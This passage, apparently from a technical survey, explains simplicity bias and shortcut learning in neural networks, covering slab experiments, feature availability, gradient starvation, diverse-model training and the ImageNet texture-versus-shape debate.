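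A network that has already learned to use a complex feature can keep using it to some extent after a simple one becomes available. Shah and colleagues trained a network on slabs alone, replaced a slab it was not using with a linear feature, and continued training. The network kept using slabs but also began to use the linear feature. When they instead started from a blend of the trained weights and random weights that was at least half random, the network ended up relying only on the linear feature.

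### The price of the simple feature

In these datasets every feature is perfectly predictive, so preferring the simplest one does not reduce accuracy on data from the same source. Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less predictive by drawing its value, for 10% of examples, from the gap between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of the label. A threshold at zero classifies half of those examples correctly by chance, so the linear feature was 95% predictive. The other 49 features, all 7-slabs, were still 100% predictive.

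They trained fully connected networks of six sizes on 40,000 examples, and for each size they kept the best of 180 combinations of training settings. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and it fell to 50% when they shuffled the linear feature. Networks of the same sizes reached about 100% when trained on slabs alone, so adding a simple but less reliable feature lowered test accuracy by about five percentage points.

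About 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples are disambiguating examples, in which the linear feature points to the wrong label and every slab points to the right one. The networks memorised most of these exceptions, so their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above the 95% that the linear feature allows. A simple rule with a long list of exceptions also fits the training data, and gradient descent found that combination before it found a slab. Shah and colleagues caution that their search over settings does not prove that every version of gradient descent would fail here.

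Relying on one feature also makes a network easy to fool. A classifier that averaged the evidence from all $d$ features would tolerate a change to the input of size about $\sqrt{d}$, since an attacker would have to alter many features at once. The trained networks tolerate only changes up to a fixed size, however many features there are. A single small change made the networks misclassify most inputs, and 99.6% of that change was in the linear feature. Networks with different architectures were vulnerable to nearly the same change.

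### What the theorem proves

Shah and colleagues also prove that this preference arises in a simplified case. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the linear feature equals $y$. The slab feature is $0$ for negative examples and $1$ or $-1$, at random, for positive ones. The remaining $d-2$ inputs are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with very small random starting weights, and training changes only the weights into that layer.

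The theorem applies when the number of training steps does not grow with $d$, the batches are large, and the training set has at least about $d^2$ examples. With high probability, the network then makes almost no errors on new data, and its weights on the linear feature are at least about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as its weights on the slab. The slab weights barely move from their starting values. The result holds even if the slab separates the classes by a much wider gap than the linear feature does. The theorem does not cover deeper networks or data with many slabs.

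A rough calculation explains the factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Early in training, the update to a hidden unit's weight for input $x_i$ is proportional to the average of $y x_i$ over the examples on which the unit is active. For the linear feature, $y x_1 = 1$ on every example, so the contributions all add up. For the slab, negative examples contribute nothing, and positive examples contribute $+1$ and $-1$ about equally often, so the contributions almost cancel. They don't cancel completely because the unit is slightly more likely to be active when the slab input has the same sign as the unit's weight for it. This imbalance is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ because the many noise inputs mostly determine whether the unit is active.

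The bands of a 5-slab and a 7-slab are both symmetric about zero, so neither feature's average differs between the classes. Networks still relied on the 5-slab rather than the 7-slabs every time. On this account, networks rely on the linear feature because its average differs between the classes, but that can't be the whole explanation for simplicity bias if the bias also appears when the averages don't differ.

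### Dependence on a few directions

The shuffling test requires someone to know the features in advance. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extend it to data for which nobody has a list of features. They look for a small set of directions in the space of inputs. Let $P$ be the projection that keeps the part of an input lying along those directions, and let $P_\perp$ keep the rest. A network $f$ has a low-dimensional simplicity bias if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

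$$f(Px + P_\perp x') \approx f(x),$$

so that replacing everything outside the chosen directions hardly changes the output. Their definition also requires that a separate model trained only on $P_\perp x$ should reach high accuracy. Without that condition, a network that ignored pure noise would count as biased.

Their theorem assumes that the features are independent given the label, that exactly one of them, the linear feature, separates the classes with a single threshold and a wide enough gap, and that at least one other separates them in a more complicated way. If training an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer converges, and some technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the linear feature, however many others there are. The proof relies on an earlier result that such training finds the network with the largest margin for a given total size of weights. Roughly,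 a boundary with several bends needs more weight to produce the same output, so the largest-margin network does not use the complex features. This margin is measured in the network's output, so the same network can still have a small margin in the sense that matters for resisting attacks.

Morwani and colleagues tested the definition on real photographs, using a small network whose 2,048 inputs came from a large image network already trained on other pictures. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the small network's accuracy was 79.5%. It fell only to 75.9% when they kept ten directions and swapped everything else between images, but to 9.3%, about chance, when they swapped just those ten. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 91.9% before swapping and 91.5% when they kept three directions and swapped the rest. The Waterbirds network ignored the rest less completely than networks did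 in the artificial data, since swapping it still changed the raw scores by about 25%. The figures also don't show whether the three directions represent the bird, the scenery or a mixture of the two.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, explain how a network comes to depend on so few directions. They consider a network with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. Its output is close to zero at first, so every example pulls on the weights with equal strength and the hidden units do not affect one another. Apart from a slight smoothing of the ReLU, the training of a unit whose weights point in direction $v$ then depends only on

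$$G(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \max(0,\, v \cdot x_i),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. Units turn toward directions in which $|G|$ is larger, and they grow exponentially at a rate given by its value. Those that reach the highest value of $|G|$ soon dwarf the rest. The winning directions depend on the data and not on how many units the network has.

In the dataset Shah and colleagues use for their theorem, $|G|$ is 1/4 along the linear feature and 1/8 along the slab, so a unit that stayed aligned with the slab would grow tenfold in the time a unit aligned with the linear feature grew a hundredfold.

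The proof for early training holds for almost any dataset, but it requires starting weights close to zero. Tsoy and Konstantinov's result for the end of training covers only data with four clusters in which opposite clusters share a label, so no straight line separates the classes. It also relies on an assumption about a four-unit network, which they checked by simulation. When they trained a network of 4,096 units on such data, nearly every unit ended up pointing in one of four directions.

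### Absent or only unused

If a network's output does not change when the vehicles change, the network may have discarded the vehicle half of the input in its early layers, or it may still compute something about the vehicle that its last layer gives no weight. The difference matters because someone could repair the second kind of network with a little new data, without retraining it from scratch.

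In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed repairing a trained network by refitting only its last layer on data from the distribution on which the network would be used. They argued that networks trained with shortcut features often learn the core features too, and that refitting the last layer is enough to recover them.

Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, changed how the original experiment paired digits with photographs. The digit 1 appeared with either a car or a cat, and the digit 2 with either a dog or a truck. The label was the content of the photograph, so the digit only narrowed the options to two. The network used both features in sequence. When Du tested it on every combination, it classified 99.7% of images with a 1 as "car" or "cat", and chose between them based on the photograph. It classified a dog with a 1 as "cat" 99% of the time. As Du points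 out, the neglect of photographs in the original experiment therefore depends on the digit being sufficient to determine the label.

The same ordering appeared at three levels when Du added a white patch in the corner of the image. The network narrowed the options by patch, then by digit and then by photograph. In another test, Du inverted the colours of the digits 0 to 4 and left 5 to 9 unchanged. The network sorted new images by background colour first, so it classified most 4s on a black background as 9s.

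When digits and photographs were combined freely, the network with two photographs per digit scored 49%. Refitting the last layer raised this to 68%, while a network trained on the photographs alone scored 88%. Most of the remaining gap comes from distinctions that the network didn't need to learn from the photographs because the digit already made them. The refitted network told vehicles from animals 97.6% of the time. When it got the group right, it gave the right label about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 89% for the network trained on photographs alone. So the network had learned some of what distinguishes a car from a truck, but not enough for a new last layer to match the network trained on photographs alone.

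Tsoy and Konstantinov ran a harder version in which each of the ten digits always appeared with one of the ten photograph classes, so the digit alone now determined the label. They refitted the last layer at intervals during training, using images in which the pairing was random. Accuracy on the photographs peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on photographs alone and 10% for guessing. In one version of the test, accuracy then fell by about eight points between the 64th and the 256th pass through the data. This fall fits their prediction that long training on an easy feature erodes the others, but it disappeared when they removed the regularisation from the refitted layer.

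The most recent evidence comes from a doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026), which reuses the original pairs of 0 with car and 1 with truck. Yunis trains a small fully connected network and finds the three strongest input directions in each layer's weights using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into components ranked by strength. He then trains a new network from scratch, removing those directions from its weights and from every update, and repeats this for many rounds.

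In the first rounds, swapping 0s and 1s in the test images reversed nearly all the networks' answers, while swapping cars and trucks changed almost none. The two strongest directions in the first layer looked like digit detectors when drawn as pictures. In later rounds, the networks could no longer rely on clean digit shapes, and swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60% of images. Their ordinary test error also rose because the vehicles are harder to classify.

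Yunis also fitted a simple classifier to the middle layers of five networks from the early rounds to tell cars from trucks. It was right 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 69% for networks from later rounds, but results varied by about four points between runs. Yunis warns that the absolute figures are probably too high because the classifier is nearly as large as the network. The 65% may not reflect anything the networks learned, since layers with random weights would also pass on some information about the vehicle.

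Together, these experiments support the claim that the networks' outputs completely ignore the complex feature when the simple one is sufficient, but not the stronger claim that the networks' internal representations contain no information about it. Refitting the last layer is at best a partial remedy when the shortcut holds for every training example. This is a much harsher condition than in the usual Waterbirds set, where the shortcut fails for some examples.

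### Training models to disagree

Training several networks from different random seeds does not reveal the other rules that fit the data when one feature is clearly the simplest. Shah and colleagues first tested groups of networks on a dataset made only of equally simple 5-slabs, with few enough examples that each network reached about 75% test accuracy. Different networks relied on different slabs, and averaging the predictions of ten networks raised accuracy by about 20 points. They then repeated the test with a noisy linear feature beside 7-slabs. Every network relied on the linear feature and made the same mistakes, so averaging ten networks left accuracy at 75%.

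The networks therefore have to be trained in a way that makes them differ. Morwani and colleagues train one network, remove the few directions it uses from the data, and train a second on what remains. On Waterbirds, 15% of the two networks' mistakes were not shared, compared with 3% when the second network was trained in the ordinary way. Yunis's method applies a similar idea inside every layer over repeated rounds. On larger image networks, however, it did no better than a group of networks trained from different seeds (30.4% against 29.8% on a new classification task). He suspects that the networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form. Penalising networks directly for representing images in similar ways worked better, reaching 35.7%, but for language models none of his methods improved on groups trained from different seeds.

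Teney and colleagues instead train all the models at once. Each must fit the training labels. For every training image, the method also computes each model's input gradient, a list showing how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. If two models have similar gradients, they respond to the same parts of the image. The loss therefore includes, for each pair of models $f_1$ and $f_2$, the penalty

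$$\cos^2\!\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\ \nabla_x f_2(x)\big),$$

which is 1 when the gradients point along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles.

The models can satisfy this penalty while all still classifying by digit. An image has thousands of pixels, so each model can rely on a few different, isolated pixels of the same digit, which puts the gradients at right angles. To prevent this, Teney and colleagues use unlabelled images to learn which variations occur in natural pictures, and add a second penalty on any part of a gradient that falls outside those variations. In an optional last step, they remove both penalties and train each model further on only the pixels to which it responds more strongly than the other models do.

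They tested the method on collages of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. All four tiles agree with the label in training. Each of four test sets keeps one tile informative and randomises the other three. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best model on each test set.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
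| Ordinary | 99.8 | 50.0 | about 50 | 50.0 |
| Earlier gradient penalty, 128 models | 98.7 | 84.9 | 71.6 | 61.5 |
| Both penalties, 8 models | 96.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
| Both penalties and further training, 8 models | 99.7 | 90.9 | 81.4 | 67.4 |
| Trained on data like the test set | 99.9 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 68.6 |

With further training, the best of eight models came close to the ceiling on every tile. The ceiling for vehicles is low because the networks were small, with only two layers. The experiment shows that the same architecture and training data allow at least four rules, but ordinary training finds only one of them.

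Lee and colleagues, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train two models that both fit the labelled data but whose predictions disagree as much as possible on unlabelled images from the setting where the designer intends to use the models. In the cow and camel example, these could be photographs of cows in the desert. The method needs such images in advance. Teney and colleagues add that two models could not cover the four rules in their collages.

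### Choosing among the models

To get the scores in the table, someone must already know which of the eight models to use on each test set. Neither the training data nor a held-out set can show which model to use, because all eight fit both.

The same problem arises with medical images. Teney and colleagues applied their method to Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue, where the task is to detect tumours in images from hospitals that supplied no training data. They kept a trained network fixed and replaced only its final classifier. The ordinary classifier reached 68.4% accuracy on the test hospitals, while the best of twelve diverse ones reached 81.6%, so the fixed layers contained useful information that the ordinary classifier did not use. But some of the twelve were worse than the ordinary one, and the better classifiers could not be identified from their accuracy on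 images from the training hospitals. Accuracy on a different set of new hospitals was not a reliable guide either, since the best model there was usually not the best on the test hospitals.

A small number of labelled test images was enough to choose among the models. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, the models' accuracy on this sample had a correlation above 0.99 with their accuracy on the rest. An expert could also choose a model by inspecting which parts of the image each one uses. Both methods rely on information from outside the original training set. Training diverse models reduces how much of this information is needed, because the choice is only among a handful of finished models.

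Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, study a later stage, when a trained model adapts without labels to the images it receives in use. A common method makes the model's predictions on these images more confident by lowering their entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In five runs on blurred photographs, the final entropies ranged only from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6% accuracy, so confidence would have been a poor guide for choosing among the models.

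Their method keeps several adapted copies of some of the model's layers, makes them differ by penalizing similar input gradients, and averages their predictions. Across fifteen kinds of image corruption, with the model adapting to one image at a time, this raised the average accuracy of one image network from 60.6% to 63.1%. Averaging copies without the penalty reached 62.2%. Averaging avoids having to choose one copy and helps when the copies make different mistakes, but if most of them classified birds by the scenery, the average would too.

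## When an easy feature beats a more accurate one

In the slab experiments, the features differed in how complicated a boundary they needed. But even when two features need equally simple boundaries, one can be much easier for a network to use, perhaps because its values are larger or it fills more of an image. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this ease of use a feature's availability. They distinguish it from predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right label. They found that a network can rely on the less predictive of two features because that feature is more available.

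### Two features that always agree

A linear model with two inputs is enough to show how availability works. Suppose a quantity $z$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the label equals $z$. The first input is $4z$ and the second is $z$, so the two features always agree, but the first has four times the scale. With weights $a$ and $b$, the model outputs $(4a + b)z$, which is right whenever

$$4a + b = 1.$$

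Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation. With $(0, 1)$, the first input has no effect. With $(1/4, 0)$, the second has no effect, and with $(1/2, -1)$, the second counts as evidence for the wrong answer.

Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to its input, so every update is a multiple of $(4, 1)$. If the weights start at zero, they always have the form $(4t, t)$. The error vanishes when $16t + t = 1$, which gives $a = 4/17$ and $b = 1/17$. The first feature then supplies $16/17$ of the output and the second $1/17$. A fourfold difference in scale produces this sixteenfold difference in influence because a larger input leads to both a larger weight and a larger effect per unit of weight. If a later input has $+1$ for the first feature and $-1$ for the second, the output is $15/17$, which has the same sign as the first feature.

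Of all the pairs that fit, this pair has the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. Its sum is $1/17$, compared with $1/16$ for $(1/4, 0)$ and $1$ for $(0, 1)$. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) gives the general argument for linear models. If the starting weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs, as zero is, they remain one after every step, and the only exact solution of this form is the one with the smallest norm. If "simple" means "small norm", gradient descent has a simplicity bias here even though the loss includes no penalty for large weights. But the solution it reaches depends on the starting weights. Weights that start at $(0, 1)$ already fit the data, so they never move, and the whole output comes from the second feature.

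This rule is less exact for ReLU models. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that, on high-dimensional data, gradient descent ends near but not exactly at the minimum-norm solution.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Real features differ in both predictivity and availability, so Hermann and colleagues built data that let them set each separately. Every example has two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut feature and $z_c$ for the core feature. Each number follows a bell curve centred on a positive value for one class and on the opposite negative value for the other. The number's sign predicts the label, and moving the two centres further apart makes that prediction more accurate. The core feature is always 90% predictive, and the shortcut is never more predictive than the core.

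They set availability by multiplying each number by a scale and placing the result along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. Changing the scale affects neither how predictive a feature is nor the shape of the boundary it needs.

Some use of the shortcut is reasonable in these data. The core feature is wrong 10% of the time, and the shortcut can help to correct it. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the optimal classifier, which they computed with linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method. If the shortcut is 85% predictive, for example, the optimal classifier gives it about two-fifths as much weight as the core feature. They tested both classifiers on $n = 900$ combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, spread evenly over a grid. If $\hat{y}$ is a classifier's answer, $+1$ or $-1$, its reliance on the shortcut is

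$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\Big|\sum \hat{y}\,\operatorname{sign}(z_s)\Big| - \Big|\sum \hat{y}\,\operatorname{sign}(z_c)\Big|\right).$$

A classifier's reliance on the shortcut is about 1 if it uses only the shortcut and about −1 if it uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

When the core feature and the shortcut were both 90% predictive, eight-layer ReLU networks relied more on whichever had the larger scale. If the shortcut's scale was large enough relative to the core feature's, they relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. In a test where the shortcut was 85% predictive and had 64 times the scale of the core feature, deeper networks had a larger bias. ReLU and tanh networks also had a larger bias than linear networks, which have no activation functions, and a single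 hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

Hermann and colleagues then made images containing a circle and a square, whose colours carried the values of the two features, $z_s$ and $z_c$. A ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, relied more on the circle as its area grew. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when it was less predictive. This suggests one reason networks use backgrounds so readily, since a background usually covers more pixels than the object in front of it.

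They tested that explanation on Waterbirds, with the bird 99% predictive and the background less so. As the background became more predictive, the network's answers depended on it much more than the optimal classifier's did. When the bird and background didn't match, the network classified the image by the bird more often if the researchers had trained it on larger birds, or on backgrounds with patches missing or the colour removed. These changes don't affect how predictive the bird is, so the choice of feature can't depend on predictivity alone.

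### Why the linear networks showed little bias

Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks, whereas the linear model with inputs $4z$ and $z$ relies almost entirely on the larger one. The results differ because the two features in the experiments often disagree, so only one linear function minimises the squared error. Rescaling a feature does not change that function, because a feature with four times the scale needs a quarter of the weight. A linear network that trains for long enough finds this function, and for these data its decision boundary is the same as the optimal classifier's. In the example with $4z$ and $z$, the features never disagree, so many linear functions fit the data equally well, and the path of gradient descent determines which one the model learns.

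Hermann and colleagues also use the neural tangent kernel to prove a result about linear and ReLU networks. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of the weights. The kernel $k(x, x')$ then describes how much a training step on example $x'$ changes the output for $x$. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output that the network learns independently of one another, and it learns those with larger eigenvalues faster.

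Let the two features have scales $a_1$ and $a_2$ and class centres at $\pm\mu_1$ and $\pm\mu_2$, with very little spread around the centres. A linear network then has only one pattern to learn, which is proportional to

$$a_1^2\mu_1 z_1 + a_2^2\mu_2 z_2.$$

Hermann and colleagues measure bias by how much the shape of the learned function changes when they slightly rescale one feature. With only one pattern, rescaling changes the size of the output but not its shape, so the measure is zero for both features and the linear network counts as unbiased under the theorem. But with scales of 4 and 1 and equal centres, the pattern weights the features 16 to 1, as in the worked example. The theorem therefore does not show that linear networks treat redundant features equally.

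Under the proof's approximation, a ReLU network has two patterns, and rescaling a feature changes their mixture. The function is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, so if two features are equally predictive, it is always more sensitive to the one with the larger scale. If the shortcut is 85% predictive and the core feature 90%, the formula implies that the function becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's scale is only about 1.24 times the core feature's. This is better evidence about the direction of the bias than about its size, since the two sensitivities are equal up to the eighth derivative and first differ in the ninth. The proof also replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

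### Gradient starvation

The kernel result concerns what a network finally learns, while another explanation concerns how features compete during training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength.

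Most classifiers train with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the network gives to the correct label. With two classes, the gradient from each example is proportional to $1 - p$. Before training, $p$ is about 0.5. Suppose the network then learns an easy feature that raises $p$ to 0.99. This lowers $1 - p$ from 0.5 to 0.01, so the example provides a fiftieth as much signal for learning any other feature as it did at the start. Learning a harder feature then hardly reduces the loss any further.

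Pezeshki and colleagues showed the effect with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a line could barely separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

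They define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. They prove that this happens in very wide networks when two features differ in strength and occur together in some but not all examples. As Hermann and colleagues point out, this notion of strength combines predictivity with availability, so the theorem does not separate the effects of the two.

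To reduce starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on the square of the network's outputs. The penalty discourages very confident answers, so the examples keep supplying a gradient after the network has learned the easy feature. They tested the penalty on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, so gender is a shortcut for hair colour. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

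They also used digits coloured red or green, with digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still learned colour, as shown by its score of only 9.4% on images that contained nothing else, but it also learned digit shapes. This second result is weaker evidence that easy features can beat more accurate ones, because colour was the more accurate feature in training. The researchers had made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape was at most 75% predictive. The researchers also tuned the penalty's strength on the test data.

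Longer training may not overcome starvation, even though cross-entropy never quite reaches zero and so always leaves some gradient for learning the harder feature. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input always equalled the label. Another matched it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly. But even after 50,000 passes through the training data, it did no better than chance on test data in which the large input matched the label only 10% of the time. Using only the input that always equalled the label would have given 100% accuracy.

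The model relies on the shortcut because cross-entropy steers a linear model towards the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 in the right direction. On the 90% of examples where the shortcut is right, a weight of 0.1 on it contributes as much to the output as a weight of 1 on the perfect input. The model used noise to memorise the exceptions, much as the networks did with the 95% predictive linear feature and the slabs. Puli and colleagues prove that a classifier combining the shortcut with noise can have smaller weights than any classifier that relies more on the perfect input.

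The result depends on the loss. Puli and colleagues also prove that, with more examples than inputs, the only linear classifier that gives every example the same margin is the one that uses only the perfect input. Squared error on labels of $+1$ and $-1$ reaches zero only when all margins are equal, so minimizing it would lead to that classifier here. Puli and colleagues proposed new losses that encourage equal margins, which reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

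But controlling margins doesn't always remove the bias. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, consider linear networks on data that form clusters of unequal size, such as many waterbirds on water and few on land. In their simplest case, the clusters lie in perpendicular directions. If a cluster contains a share $\pi$ of the data, its centre is at distance $m$ from zero and the average variance within clusters is $v$, then squared error gives its direction a weight of size

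$$\frac{\pi m}{v + \pi m^2}.$$

Suppose $m = 1$ and $v = 0.1$. A cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.83, and one with 2.5% gets 0.20. If $v$ is only 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.96. The effect therefore depends on spread within clusters, which the theorem of Hermann and colleagues assumes is absent. Lim and colleagues also prove that a very strong penalty on outputs turns the cross-entropy boundary into the squared-error one, which can still favour the shortcut. This bias has a different origin from the one in the worked example. The formula describes the best linear fit to the whole distribution, which gives up accuracy on rare clusters to gain accuracy on common ones, so the bias does not come from a choice between rules that fit equally well.

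### Features readable before training

An explanation based on availability is more useful if someone can measure availability without first seeing which feature the network picks. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) did this by showing images of coloured, textured shapes to networks with random weights, then fitting a linear classifier to the networks' upper layers to see which features it could read. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

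They then trained networks on images in which two of these features always agreed. Afterwards, colour was much easier to read than shape, and shape much easier than texture, the same order as in the random networks. In some layers, the less readable feature of the pair became harder to read than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

The same paper tested an easy feature against a more accurate one. Each input had 32 bits. Half of the bits carried a feature that a linear model could read, and the other half carried one that required an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. The harder feature was always 90% predictive. When the easy one was 80% predictive, a small fully connected network already relied more on it.

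Lim and colleagues propose a kernel-based measure of availability, which is high when a set of labels lines up with the patterns that have the largest eigenvalues. The network learns these patterns fastest. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones for a ResNet-18 pretrained on other images. But they found those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on the test set, so they were using the measure to explain predictions they had already observed. By contrast, the order that Hermann and Lampinen measured was available before any training.

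### Transformers and parity features

If availability depends on how easily a particular network extracts a feature, different architectures may learn different features from the same data. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares two architectures, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) and the transformer. An MLP is a plain fully connected network. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, treats its input as a sequence and learns which positions to combine.

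Paren builds every feature from a parity rule. Each feature has $d$ bits, and the rule outputs 1 if an odd number of bits in a hidden half are 1. A network that has found only some of the relevant bits does no better than chance, so it cannot improve by finding one relevant bit at a time. Longer features are less available because there are more possible halves, 70 when $d = 8$ and 12,870 when $d = 16$. Randomly flipping a fixed share of the answers sets the predictivity.

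Paren found that, when trained on one feature at a time, the transformers learned short rules despite noisy labels, while the MLPs often memorised the noise. The MLPs did better with long features, which the transformers struggled to learn even when the features were perfectly predictive.

In another test, each input contained five short features that were 60% predictive and one longer feature that was always right. If the errors of the short features are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 training examples, both the MLPs and the transformers fitted the training data almost perfectly but used the perfect feature poorly once it had ten or more bits. When the short features had only two bits each, both could still use a perfect feature of up to 12 bits, so the outcome also depended on the competing features. With an unlimited supply of new examples,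 the MLPs improved and the transformers often got worse. The next section discusses this effect of dataset size.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as MLPs of the same nominal width and used a different learning rate and more regularisation. Paren chose the sizes so that both kinds of network would succeed on some features and fail on others. Some of the transformers' resistance to noise may come from the extra regularisation. The experiments still show that a ranking of features by availability in one training set-up need not hold in another.

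### Texture and shape in photographs

The best-known natural example comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that is widely used to train image networks. Shape and texture usually agree in photographs, since an object shaped like an elephant nearly always has elephant skin. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a method that repaints one image in the style of another to produce 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, and between 17% and 43% for three other convolutional networks.

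Texture is also highly predictive in ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline. The correct class was still among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. On this version, the patch network scored 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose shape in 81% of its answers on the conflict pictures, so the architecture can learn to use shape when texture doesn't help.

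*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the conflict pictures. The repainting carried over colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. It covered the background as well as the object, so the texture filled more of the picture than the shape did. People answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

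Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt overall shape. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

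| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when images were shuffled in small tiles than when their texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The modern version has the same architecture, so much of this reliance comes from the training procedure. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have flaws. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds artificial edges between tiles. Some modern training methods also alter images in similar ways, which may have prepared the networks trained with them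 for the test.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a wall of many bottles as a texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. Both sets of results are compatible with a network that recognises objects mostly from small patterns and less from how those patterns are arranged.

The two tests also measure different things. In the worked example with inputs $4z$ and $z$, removing the larger input leaves an output of $z/17$, which still has the right sign, so accuracy stays at 100%. A removal test would therefore find no reliance on the larger feature, even though that feature determines the sign of the output whenever the two conflict. Similarly, a small loss of accuracy after smoothing doesn't show that the network would follow shape over texture when they disagree. A conflict test is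 a more direct way to predict what a network will do in such cases, provided the test images do not make one feature more available than it is in ordinary photographs.

The objection about backgrounds matters because the experiments with circles and squares show that covering more pixels can be enough for a network to favor a feature. Hermann and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Tartaglini and colleagues varied how strongly the texture showed in the background of conflict pictures. As the background texture faded, the networks increasingly classified the pictures by shape.

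## How the amount of data changes the chosen feature

The same network can rely on one feature when trained on a thousand examples and on another when trained on a hundred thousand. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains such switches by treating learning as data compression. In this account, the network learns a simple rule when data are scarce and a more complicated one once there are enough examples for its greater accuracy to outweigh its complexity.

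### Learning as compression

Suppose two people have the same images, but only one of them has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses this set-up to measure how well neural networks compress data. Sending each label separately takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits per image for the handwritten digits in MNIST, or about 199,000 bits for all 60,000 training images.

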